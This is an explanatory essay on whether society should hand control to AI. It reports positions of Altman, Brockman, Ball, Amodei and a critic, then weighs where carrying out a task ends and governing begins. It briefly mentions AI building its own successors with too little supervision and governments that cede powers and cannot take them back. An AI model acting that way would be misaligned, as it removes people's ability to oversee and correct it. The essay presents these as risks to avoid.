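Opponents of a handover think that people should keep control of their future even if machines would manage it better. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). On November 30, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence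 becomes relative to people.

Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, disputes the belief that a handover is inevitable. In a lecture he later adapted as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), he argued that people who hold this belief have overestimated how fast AI displaces humans. Five or ten years ago, he argued, they would have expected systems like today's to cause far more unemployment than there is. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reported that he said he could be proved wrong if companies run entirely by AI began to beat human competitors.

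Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the idea that he wanted people to surrender their free will "absurd". He also called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" and said AI should answer to democratic processes, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. He wrote that letting AI carry out whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, is clearly desirable in many cases and will save lives. But he said some uses may have to slow down or stop, including AI that builds its own successors with too little supervision. He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", as quoted by Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*.

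Axios stood by its report, which also cited Amodei's earlier remarks. In February he had said that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Those remarks fit his distinction between tasks and governance and don't contradict the report's claim about what some of his employees believe.

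In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026), who writes from outside the industry, objects to companies building machines that can replace people. He argues that nobody voted for this, so an executive who is doing it can't easily claim to be defending democracy.

Amodei and Altman reject the same thing in nearly the same words, so their stated positions are closer than their quarrel suggests. The comparison with cars is weaker than its supporters think. People agree on what a crash is, can count crashes with and without driving software, and can take a bad car off the road. But they don't agree on what good government is, no country could serve as a fair control group, and a government that has handed over its powers may be unable to get them back.

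But the line between carrying out a task and governing is not always clear. An AI that divides a national health budget between cancer drugs and care for the elderly does both, because dividing the money also decides who will live longer. Elected officials could set its goals, publish its choices and keep the power to replace it. After 20 years, they would still be in charge only if someone in the health ministry could still draw up a budget without the AI.
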